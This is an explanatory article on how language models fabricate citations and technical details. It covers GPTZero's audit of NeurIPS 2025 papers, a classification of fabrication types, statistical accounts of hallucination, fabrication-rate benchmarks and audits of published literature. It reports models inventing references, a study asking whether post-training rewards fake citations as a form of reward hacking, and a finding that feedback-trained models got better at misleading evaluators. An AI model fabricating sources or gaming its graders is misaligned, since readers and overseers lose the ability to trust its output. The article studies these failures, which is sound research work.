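# Fabricated citations and technical details that look right to experts

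## What counts as a fabricated source or detail

A fabricated citation is a reference to a paper, court case, report or quotation that does not exist. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily write such references. They also invent uncited details, such as a laboratory method that nobody has used. People have used these programs to draft papers, legal briefs and official reports, and many expert readers have missed the inventions in them. Many of these inventions are field-typical, meaning they have the names, vocabulary, form and content that a practitioner would expect.

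### One reference, piece by piece

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, proposed a better way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers, which helps detect made-up answers. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective AI conferences, accepted the paper. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, later scanned 4,841 accepted papers with its citation checker. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, listed 13 of this paper's references as fabricated. It is unknown how these references got into the paper. Ansari (2026), who sorted all 100 of GPTZero's published examples into types in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, notes that such a list doesn't show whether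 a reference came from fraud, careless use of an AI tool or an honest mistake.

One of the 13 is titled "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks". Few-shot learning means getting a model to do a task from a handful of examples, and a transformer is the network design behind most language models, so the title makes sense to anyone in the field. GPTZero found no paper with that title. The abbreviation is real, though. *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) gave the name EFL to a method that turns a language task into the question of whether one sentence follows from another, then trains a small model on as few as eight examples. Park and Cho's method also relies on a model that makes this judgment, so the real EFL paper would have been a relevant reference. The fake has the same abbreviation, year and first author's surname as the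 real paper, so it may be a garbled version of it, but nobody has shown that.

The reference lists the authors as Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song and Zhilin Zhang. A researcher on language models would know at least the first three, who have all published on testing such models.

The EFL reference also gives an arXiv number. arXiv is the main server for AI preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review, and the first four digits of each paper's number give the year and month. The number in the reference is real and dates from July 2021, which matches the stated year. It leads to *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to phrase a task so that a language model can complete it. None of the five authors named in the reference wrote the survey. However, its abstract mentions few-shot learning, so a reader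 who followed the link and glanced at the page would have found a real article on a related subject and could easily have been satisfied.

Three checks apply to a reference like this one. An *existence check* looks for the cited source, and here a search for the title is enough to show that it doesn't exist. A *metadata check* compares every part of the reference (authors, title, venue, year, identifier) with the record found. In the EFL reference, only the year matches the paper that the number leads to. A *support check* involves reading the source to see whether it supports the writer's claim, which is impossible here because there is no source to read.

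### The kinds of fabrication

The EFL reference combines two kinds of fabrication. It is a blended citation, which joins real people and a real abbreviation to a made-up title, and it has a mismatched identifier, a working number that leads to a different work. Ansari found such overlaps throughout the NeurIPS examples, so a single reference can fit several of the kinds below.

Some references are *invented outright*. Another entry from the same list credits Asma Issa, George Mohler and John Johnson with a 2018 conference paper on recognising paraphrases, and gives page numbers. GPTZero's staff found no match for the authors or the title, and no such paper in the conference volume.

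*Blended citations* are harder to sort out, because a search can turn up something real. Park and Cho compared their method with an existing one by Aichberger, Schweighofer, Ielanskyi and Hochreiter, which they had reimplemented. In GPTZero's list, their reference to that work names "Franz Aichberger, Lily Chen, and John Smith" and shortens the title, but has the right conference and year. A copy of their paper on arXiv gives the genuine reference. So a fabricated reference can be attached to a true statement about work that the authors plainly knew. Another NeurIPS paper combined the title of a genuine paper on predicting clicks with the authors, year and conference of a different genuine paper.

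A *mismatched identifier* can be an arXiv number or a digital object identifier (DOI), which journals mostly use. A DOI is a string beginning with "10." that a publisher registers for an article and that links to the article's current location online. A made-up DOI may lead nowhere, which reveals the fabrication, or it may belong to another article.

Law has an older system that serves the same purpose. A case citation such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954) gives the names of the parties and the place where the decision is printed, which here is volume 347 of United States Reports, starting at page 483. Such a series is called a reporter, and its volumes print court decisions one after another. If a fabricated citation uses real volume and page numbers, they will therefore lead to a different case. A lawyer can do the existence check in a minute or so by typing the citation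 into a legal database. The support check takes longer because someone has to read the decision.

A *misrepresented source* is a real source that the writer cites for something it does not say. The reference itself can be correct down to the page number. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis by Leung and colleagues, which Fang and colleagues summarise, found that fewer than one in five of the citing works mentioned that the letter concerned only hospital patients. Much of opioid addiction arises in home use, which the letter did not cover.

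The last kind, a *false technical detail*, is a statement about what something is or how it works that sounds like the field but has no basis in fact. It includes no reference. Park and Cho give an example of what a model might say when it does not know how to measure the Hubble constant (the rate at which the universe expands): "analyzing the oscillation patterns of intergalactic neutrino winds using quantum parallax interferometry". Neutrinos, parallax and interferometry are all part of astronomy, but the method is made up. Park and Cho also give a genuine answer, which uses the different arrival times of light from one distant quasar when a galaxy in between has bent it along several paths. An outsider could not tell from the wording which method is real.

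| Kind | Existence check | Metadata check | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented outright | Fails | No record to compare | No source to read |
| Blended citation | Can pass, if the search uses only a part that is real | Fails | Depends on which real work the reader opens |
| Mismatched identifier | Seems to pass if the reader only follows the link | Fails | Usually fails, as the linked work is a different one |
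| Misrepresented source | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| False technical detail without a citation | Nothing to look up | Nothing to compare | Nothing to read |

To check a technical detail, the reader has to find a source that the writer never gave or test the claim. Looking up the named method or component is the closest equivalent to checking whether a cited source exists.

Under these definitions, a reference with a misspelled surname or a wrong year is not fabricated if a reader can still tell which work the author meant. Some errors are harder to classify. One reference that GPTZero listed cites a real paper, MuSR, but omits two of its authors, adds a researcher who was not one of them and names the wrong conference. Ansari counts it as a fabrication, a corrupted version of a real reference. An auditor with a stricter definition of fabrication might call it a bad mistake, since the title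 is enough to find the right paper. Two audits of the same proceedings can therefore reach different totals even if neither miscounted.

### Who is supposed to check

Peer reviewers are researchers, usually unpaid, who read a submitted paper and advise whether to publish it. At NeurIPS, three to five of them read each paper. Their instructions contain little about references. Fang and colleagues examined the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences in AI and human-computer interaction, and found that most have reviewers consider whether a paper is properly placed among earlier work. Only the guidelines of ICLR, another large AI conference, encouraged reviewers to look up citations, without specifying which or how many. None explained how to judge whether a citation supports the claim beside it. According to Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS can reject a paper for fabricated citations,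 but this policy is of little use unless someone checks for them.

In the US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Opposing lawyers must answer the brief, so they have a motive to read the cases it cites, and finding one that has been misrepresented helps their side. The judge may also have a law clerk, often a recent law graduate, who reads both sides' briefs, looks up the cases and helps draft the decision. A fabricated case therefore has to get past at least one reader who wants it to be wrong, while a fabricated reference in a paper usually doesn't.

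### False references before language models

References were unreliable long before chatbots. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites early studies that found wrong names, years and page numbers, and even sources that did not exist. Simkin and Roychowdhury, who studied how such errors spread, estimated that most people who cite a paper have not read it. Fang and colleagues report the estimate as 80%.

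The estimate rests on copied misprints. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 papers get the page number of the same famous article wrong, but only 20 different wrong numbers occur. At most 20 or so authors made their own slip, and the other 80 presumably copied the reference, slip included, from somebody else's list. If those who copied a misprint behave like those who copied a correct reference, then roughly four citers in five took the reference second-hand. This is better evidence of how people compile reference lists than of how much they read, since an author may read an article carefully and still paste its reference from another paper to save typing.

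Copying of this kind nearly always starts from a real work, even if the page number ends up badly wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a language model as combining names, venues and terms that often occur together in a field, which can produce a complete, correctly formatted reference to a work that does not exist. This removes a clue that readers used to rely on without thinking. When only people wrote reference lists, a tidy reference on the right subject by the right sort of author was decent evidence that someone, at some point, had seen a record of a real work.

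### Fooled, or not looking

Experts may let fabrications through because they examine a reference and are fooled, or because they never look at it. A fooled reviewer might recognise the names in the EFL reference, perhaps follow the link to a real article about few-shot learning, and accept the entry because it looks typical of the field. In that case, how convincing the fake is matters a great deal, and deeper knowledge of the subject might help or might make things worse. If reviewers never look at the entry, a crude fake works as well as a clever one, and the remedy is to have a person or program look up the reference.

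The list containing the EFL reference is some evidence that the reviewers didn't look. Three of the other 12 entries that GPTZero flagged there had arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX" instead of digits, which no practitioner expects to see. All three passed review, so the reviewers' failure to object to the far more plausible EFL reference is weak evidence of how convincing it was. That is only one paper, though, and both explanations can be true, since people tend to check what looks odd and a reference typical of the field gives them no reason to start.

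Cases like this one cannot settle the matter by themselves, because we only know about the fabrications that somebody has checked. Park posted the paper on arXiv on 24 October 2025 and a revised version on 23 January 2026, two days after Goldman (2026) reported GPTZero's findings in the *Fortune* article *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Without GPTZero's scan, the EFL reference might still be unnoticed.

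The scan covered 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and, as Ansari acknowledges, it would not catch a real source that an author had misrepresented. Because it included only accepted papers, GPTZero's list also left out any invented reference that a reviewer spotted, if the paper was then rejected or the authors removed the reference. The company's 100 examples are therefore all failures of review, and no one can work out from them how often reviewers succeed. To show that experts were fooled, we would need evidence that they examined a fabrication and accepted it.

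## Why language models invent typical-looking details, and how often

A language model's inventions can look right to experts mainly because the model learns what the references in a field look like far more thoroughly than it learns which references exist.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, partly by rewarding the answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

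The pretraining text contains millions of references, nearly all in one of a few patterns of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers. It also repeats each field's vocabulary and best-known names many thousands of times. But a particular paper's title and authors appear together only in the paper itself, the web pages that list it and the later papers that cite it. There may be thousands of these texts for a famous paper but only two or three for an obscure one.

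Suppose a user asks for a paper on few-shot learning. The model writes the reference in small pieces, choosing each from those that are probable given the request and the text so far. If the model learned in training to strongly associate a title with the authors it has already listed, the real title is by far the most probable continuation. If that association is weak or missing, hundreds of titles are about equally probable, and the model still produces one of them. The result reads like a real title because it consists of words used in papers on few-shot learning.

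In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The correct answer is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three also got the year wrong, and DeepSeek and Llama gave the wrong university, naming Harvard and MIT respectively. Yet each title would suit a researcher in learning theory, and a colleague who knew Kalai's work only roughly might accept any of them. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

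### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, also tried to prove that a base model must invent some details. Their simplest case is birthdays, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different dates, all wrong.

The argument depends on how many facts occur exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday statements, 200 of which are about people who appear in only one statement. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 never mention that person. The next new birthday statement is much like the one removed, so about 20% of the time it will be about someone new. (This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.) A base model imitates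 its training text, which mostly states birthdays and contains few admissions of not knowing one, so the model gives a date for these people too. A guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the model gets about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of birthdays wrong, even though every statement it learned from was true.

The formal version of this floor is a little lower. If *s* is the share of training statements whose subject occurs once, *E* the number of wrong answers to each question and *N* the number of training statements, then with 99% probability

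error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies in the text. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual pretraining method pushes δ towards zero, because any departure would make the model's predictions worse. The third term shrinks slowly as the number of statements grows. If δ is zero and 20% of the statements are one-offs, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million birthday statements and 18% for 100 million. For 1,000 statements, as in the example above, it guarantees nothing, although 20% is still a sensible estimate.

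A more general result in the same paper also covers facts that follow patterns. It uses the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate on this sorting task. For a birthday the model never saw, sorting is no better than a coin toss, so it fails half the time, and doubling that gives an error rate near 100%. Spelling follows regular patterns, so sorting is easy and models rarely misspell. References seem to fall between the two. An author's field rules out most titles, which is why invented ones sound right, but no pattern identifies the title the author actually used.

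Kalai and colleagues derive these results by assuming, for simplicity, that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one right answer with one way of writing it, and that users ask about the same mix of subjects as the text covers. Errors in real text would increase hallucination, as would users who ask about obscure subjects more often than the text covers them. The floor also applies only to base models. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, as Kalai and colleagues note, though it would imitate its training text poorly.

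The birthday floor applies only to the most obscure references. The result comes from an earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which concluded that pretraining gives no statistical reason to invent facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to articles and books. A paper that five others cite has appeared at least six times. Invented references to better-known work must have other causes, such as a model too small to retain everything it has seen, or post-training that rewards giving an answer over giving none.

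### Why models seldom decline

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined scored answers this way. A blind guess at someone's birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Developers compete on these tests, so models that guess have an advantage.

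The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question and deducting points for wrong answers based on that threshold. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a blind guess at a birthday would have an expected score of about −9, and "I don't know" would be a much better answer. Any answer with more than a 90% chance of being right would still be worth giving. The argument about the best test strategy is sound, but the paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring led a model to invent less.

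Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better scoring can't remove the cause of fabrication. They say a transformer always computes a next piece of text, has no part that withholds an answer, and assigns probabilities that reflect how common a pattern is, not whether a statement is true. They propose a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any claim that doesn't match. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests.

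That result supports using an outside check where a store of facts exists. It is weaker evidence that training is useless, because Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write "I don't know". They doubt that anything inside the model could trigger that answer at the right moments, but the evidence is at least partly against them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that the confidence of larger models matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

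### Asking who wrote it, three times

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models each list 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. They then asked each model, in three separate sessions, who wrote each of its titles, and measured how closely the answers agreed.

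When asked in separate sessions who wrote a paper, the models often gave the same, correct names if the paper was real, but the names tended to change if it was invented. In the example used to illustrate the method, one answer attributed a survey of communication complexity to Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein, and another to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. All seven are theoretical computer scientists, so either list would look plausible by itself. With GPT-4, scoring titles by how well the answers agreed ranked a real title above an invented one about 88% of the time (50% would be chance). Asking directly whether the title existed worked about as well. The method worked badly for the smaller models.

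So the model's output contains signs of whether a reference is real, but a user who sees only one answer can't observe them. Inventions close to a famous work are an exception, because they can pass the consistency test. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two sessions out of three, it attributed an invented title beginning *Exploratory Data Analysis* to John Tukey, who wrote the classic book of that name. A specialist would also find such titles familiar. Many of the other invented titles were mixtures of existing ones, which would produce blended citations.

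### Errors where the model has the right fact

Invented details can have causes other than missing information. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether a strong association can override a fact that a model gives correctly when asked separately. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fits both members of a pair until a last detail rules one out. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Two further questions checked whether it could supply the facts behind that detail.

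Hu and colleagues tested four model families, each with a low and a high amount of reasoning before the answer. Error rates ranged from 2.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro with little reasoning) to 37.2% (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning). Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the descriptions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These cases made up most of its errors. When both scientists' profiles were in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but made little difference to GPT-5.2's. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate deserves some caution.

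Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often names and facts appear together in training text. If that text links special relativity with Einstein often enough, a model may answer "Einstein" even when the description explicitly says the physicist did not formulate the theory. However, the researchers could not inspect the training text, and their results do not fit a simple preference for famous people. Every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, and fewer when either candidate was among the top 1% by fame. Models seem to tell well-known people apart more easily because they have more accurate information about them.

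The test always offers two real people, and Hu and colleagues say it doesn't cover open-ended invention by a model that lacks the knowledge. But it suggests another way for a reference to go wrong. A model that can name a paper's authors when asked directly may still attach the title to a more strongly associated name in the middle of a paragraph.

### Does human approval make it worse?

Human raters might reward a fake reference as readily as a real one, since the two look the same until someone searches for them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their judgments teaches a model to sound sure. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that models trained on human feedback became better at misleading their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so. That study did not concern citations.

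Naboulsi (2026) examined the link between reward hacking and invented references in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. Naboulsi put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so any reference a model gave for them was invented.

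The base models fabricated at a rate of 4.8% and the post-trained versions at 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained versions but lowered it in the original base models. The difference between the two changes was 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 after Naboulsi added three more versions. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The program scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

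These results fit the idea that approval rewards fakes, but Naboulsi concludes only "possibly, but not proven". Plain obedience would produce the same pattern, since post-training teaches a model to do what users ask, and these users asked for citations. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, and that prediction failed. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and checking whether fabrication changed with it. The study also relied on one person's labels to validate its automatic judge, and it measured how often models invent references, not how convincing those references are. So there is fair evidence that post-training makes invented references more common, but little so far that it makes each one harder to spot.

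### Rates when researchers ask for references

Fabrication rates varied widely in early tests. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The same year, Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 for titles on computer science topics and found that 46.8% were fabricated. The rate depends heavily on what researchers ask for and how they count, and the two largest recent tests differ on both.

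Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. They requested about 375,000 references and got 331,809 in usable form. A program then searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and Xu and colleagues counted a reference as invented if the program found no close match. Some of these unmatched references could instead be misprinted or missing from the databases, but a manual check of 400 of them confirmed the program's result for 392.

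The models invented half of the references (50.3%). DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate, 14.2%, followed by GLM-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at about 21% to 22%. GPT-5 reached 50.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.5% and Tencent's Hunyuan 94.9%. Letting the models search online made no consistent difference. This is surprising, because a working search should let a model copy genuine references, but the models may have seldom used it.

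The rates by subject are what one would expect if models invent more references where real papers are rarer in their training text. On average, the models invented 28.8% of references on computation and language, the field that produces language models, and 80.2% on digital libraries, a much smaller speciality. Even DeepSeek, the best of the 13 models, went from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the category for work that fits nowhere else. The real references that came up repeatedly were famous ones, such as the U-Net paper in computer vision. However, Xu and colleagues did not measure how often each paper occurs in the training text, so the role of rarity remains an inference.

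The year of publication mattered even more. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were invented, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model cannot have learned about papers that came out after developers collected its training text. Recent papers have also had less time to gather citations. Even a well-read specialist may not have seen the newest papers yet, which makes invented ones harder to spot.

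A model asked for any 20 papers on a subject can list well-known ones. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply it in full, with a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The models had no web access. Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes for each title the models gave and checked the near-matches by hand.

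Topaz and colleagues checked 24,518 responses, and 55.4% had a title that matched no indexed paper. Another 12.0% named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it. Some of these had a mismatched identifier, such as the correct title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Only 14.9% of responses were right in every detail checked. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% of responses fabricated and 31.8% fully right.

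The passages may have been unusually difficult. In 50 of the 69, the removed reference was a fabrication that Topaz and colleagues had found in print, so there was no real reference to recover. When the models invented a reference for these passages, it seldom resembled the published fake, which suggests that they were not repeating fakes already in circulation.

Most of the errors in references to real papers were in the author lists. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others. This fits the mechanism, because writers usually cite a paper in running text by its first author and "et al.", so the first author's name appears with the paper's topic far more often than the full list does. The table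 compares three models that found real papers about equally often.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those | Everything right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Checking whether the cited paper exists would pass all three at nearly the same rate, and only a metadata check would distinguish them. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so their test counted a real title with invented coauthors as valid. Their fabrication rates would be higher if they had also checked the metadata.

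Among developers that supplied models of several sizes, each one's smallest model also found the fewest real papers. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the share of real papers with a working identifier rose from 0.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 12.9% for one with 235 billion. Topaz and colleagues caution that their design can't separate size from other differences, such as newer training data, but a larger model has more room to retain rarely mentioned facts.

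Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2%, because it declined 52.1% of the requests, saying it could not supply reliable details. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, and every other model declined fewer than 3%. So developers can evidently train a model to hold back, contrary to the strongest version of Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument, but Opus 4.8 still fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give.

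### Systems that search first

Many commercial assistants now search the web before they answer, which should reduce fabrication because they can copy details from the pages they find. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten such systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited when answering research questions. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy. They counted dead addresses with an archived copy as real pages that had since disappeared.

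Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were hallucinated, depending on the system, and between 5.4% and 18.5% did not open. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as hallucinated may once have existed. But Rao and colleagues left out addresses that blocked automatic visits, and a few of those may have been false.

Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and then write a long report. Together they hallucinated 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems that ran a simpler search, but Google's agent reached 13.3% and OpenAI's only 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that one system may blend the patterns of several addresses it has retrieved into a new one, while another may cite only pages it visited. They could not see how the systems work internally, so this is a guess.

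Three newer models gave 168,021 web addresses in response to a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields. Dead links of both kinds made up 5.4% of the addresses in business, the lowest share, and 11.4% in theology, the highest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

These percentages are much lower than those of the two tests above, but they come from an easier test. An address that opens may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and Rao and colleagues did not check authors, titles or DOIs.

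Naboulsi reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that search a database of case law before answering. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited didn't support it. The rates include legal mistakes and misrepresented sources as well as invented cases, so they don't show how often the tools invent cases. A search makes it easier to cite a real case, but the tool still has to find the right one and describe it correctly.

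### From the model's output to a finished document

These rates measure how often models fabricate references under test conditions, not how often fabricated references end up in papers or briefs. Xu and colleagues describe theirs as a controlled baseline, because people seldom ask for 30 references at once with no argument to support. Topaz and colleagues note that they asked for complete bibliographic details, which users may not do. Naboulsi's experiment suggests that the wording of the request matters a good deal, since asking for citations itself increased fabrication.

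The bigger gap is that the tests don't cover what people do with the references. A researcher who gets ten may already have read four of them, look up three more and drop the rest, or may paste in all ten. Fabricated references are far less common in published papers than in model output, but that could be because authors catch most of the fakes or because they get most of their references elsewhere.

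## Fabricated references in published papers

Researchers count fabricated references in print through audits, in which a program looks up every reference in thousands or millions of papers. Unlike a list of known cases, an audit doesn't depend on a reader becoming suspicious.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the two largest audits, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. The papers include about 1.5 million preprints from arXiv, 262,000 from bioRxiv, its counterpart in biology, and 422,000 working papers in social science, law and the humanities from the Social Science Research Network (SSRN). The rest are a random tenth of the papers from 2020 to 2025 in PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

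### Counting what a search can't find

Zhao and colleagues' program looked up only the title of each reference in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of academic work, and accepted any record with a similar enough title. It matched 95.1% of the references. Most of the remaining 4.9%, which came to more than five million references, were not fabricated. Some cited news articles or other sources that the catalogues don't cover, and in others the program had misread where the title began or ended.

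The team therefore had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, pick out the non-academic entries, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%. They then looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar and accepted each one if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

A cruder search can badly overstate how many references are fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) checked 5,514 references from surveys of AI research and found no match for 939. It classified 78.5% of these as parsing failures, 16.4% as having a DOI that led nowhere, and only 5.1%, about 48 references, as works that don't exist. That classification was lenient, though, because it counted any entry whose closest match scored 25% or more as a parsing failure, and an invented title made of a field's usual words could easily score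 that high.

Some genuine references stay unmatched even after all three searches, so Zhao and colleagues never label a particular reference as fabricated. Instead, they estimate the overall rate by comparing recent papers with those from before chatbots. The unmatched share held fairly steady in all four archives through late 2022 and then rose. They treat the steady part as ordinary error and the rise above it as fabrication. If, for example, 0.5% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 0.9% were unmatched now, the estimated fabrication rate would be 0.4%, and an unmatched reference in a new paper would have a four-in-nine chance of being fabricated.

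This method works only if ordinary errors have stayed at their old level. If the catalogues had become slower to add new papers, for example, the share of unmatched references would have risen even without chatbots. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against such explanations. The arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have higher rates of fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44). This could be because fast-moving subfields both cite the newest work and adopt new tools early, but the same link holds across individual papers, which is harder to explain that way.

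Title matching also misses fakes that pair a real title with invented authors, and it may miss an invented title that is close to a real one. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran their own checking tool on the 100 fake citations from NeurIPS 2025 papers that GPTZero published. About a third had titles close to those of real papers, with an average similarity above 90 out of 100. The tool caught most of the fakes because the authors didn't match.

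### How many, and since when

The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month Zhao and colleagues covered.

| Archive | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central count is evidently scaled up from the one-in-ten sample. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for 2025. They consider this conservative, partly because their method can still match a reference to a real paper when the title is misspelled. Rates were highest in social science and computer science.

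The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Topaz, whose test of 26 models is described in the previous section, also led an audit of biomedical papers that found the sharpest rise at the same time. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, his team noted that papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. That delay is too short to explain the 18-month lag, and it doesn't apply to preprints, which authors post themselves. Zhao and colleagues suggest the rise came from changes in AI tools, as chatbots gained web search and AI research assistants began compiling references automatically. That fits the dates, but they didn't test it.

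### One or two to a paper

Zhao and colleagues found that the fakes were mostly spread across many papers, with a few in each, which suggests that a few careless authors did not produce most of them. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. The other archives showed the same pattern, though SSRN also had a noticeable rise in heavily affected papers (2.0 points, against 7.4 for lightly affected ones).

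Authors who ask a model for references, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and copy some without looking them up would be likely to end up with a few fakes among real references. Spot checks can easily miss these. A reviewer who looks up five random references in a list of 50 with one fake has a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the authors who cite fabricated works with other authors in the same field at the same time. Because they couldn't tell which unmatched references were fabricated, they worked with probabilities and fitted the equation

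*y* = α + γ + δ + β*p* + θ*q* + ε.

Here *y* is the trait being compared, such as how many papers an author had published. The terms γ and δ adjust for field and date, and ε is the part of *y* that the equation doesn't explain. For each unmatched reference, *p* is the chance that a model invented it and *q* is the chance that it is an ordinary failure to match, so the two add up to 1. Both are zero for a matched reference. The estimate of interest is β, the difference in *y* associated with fabrication.

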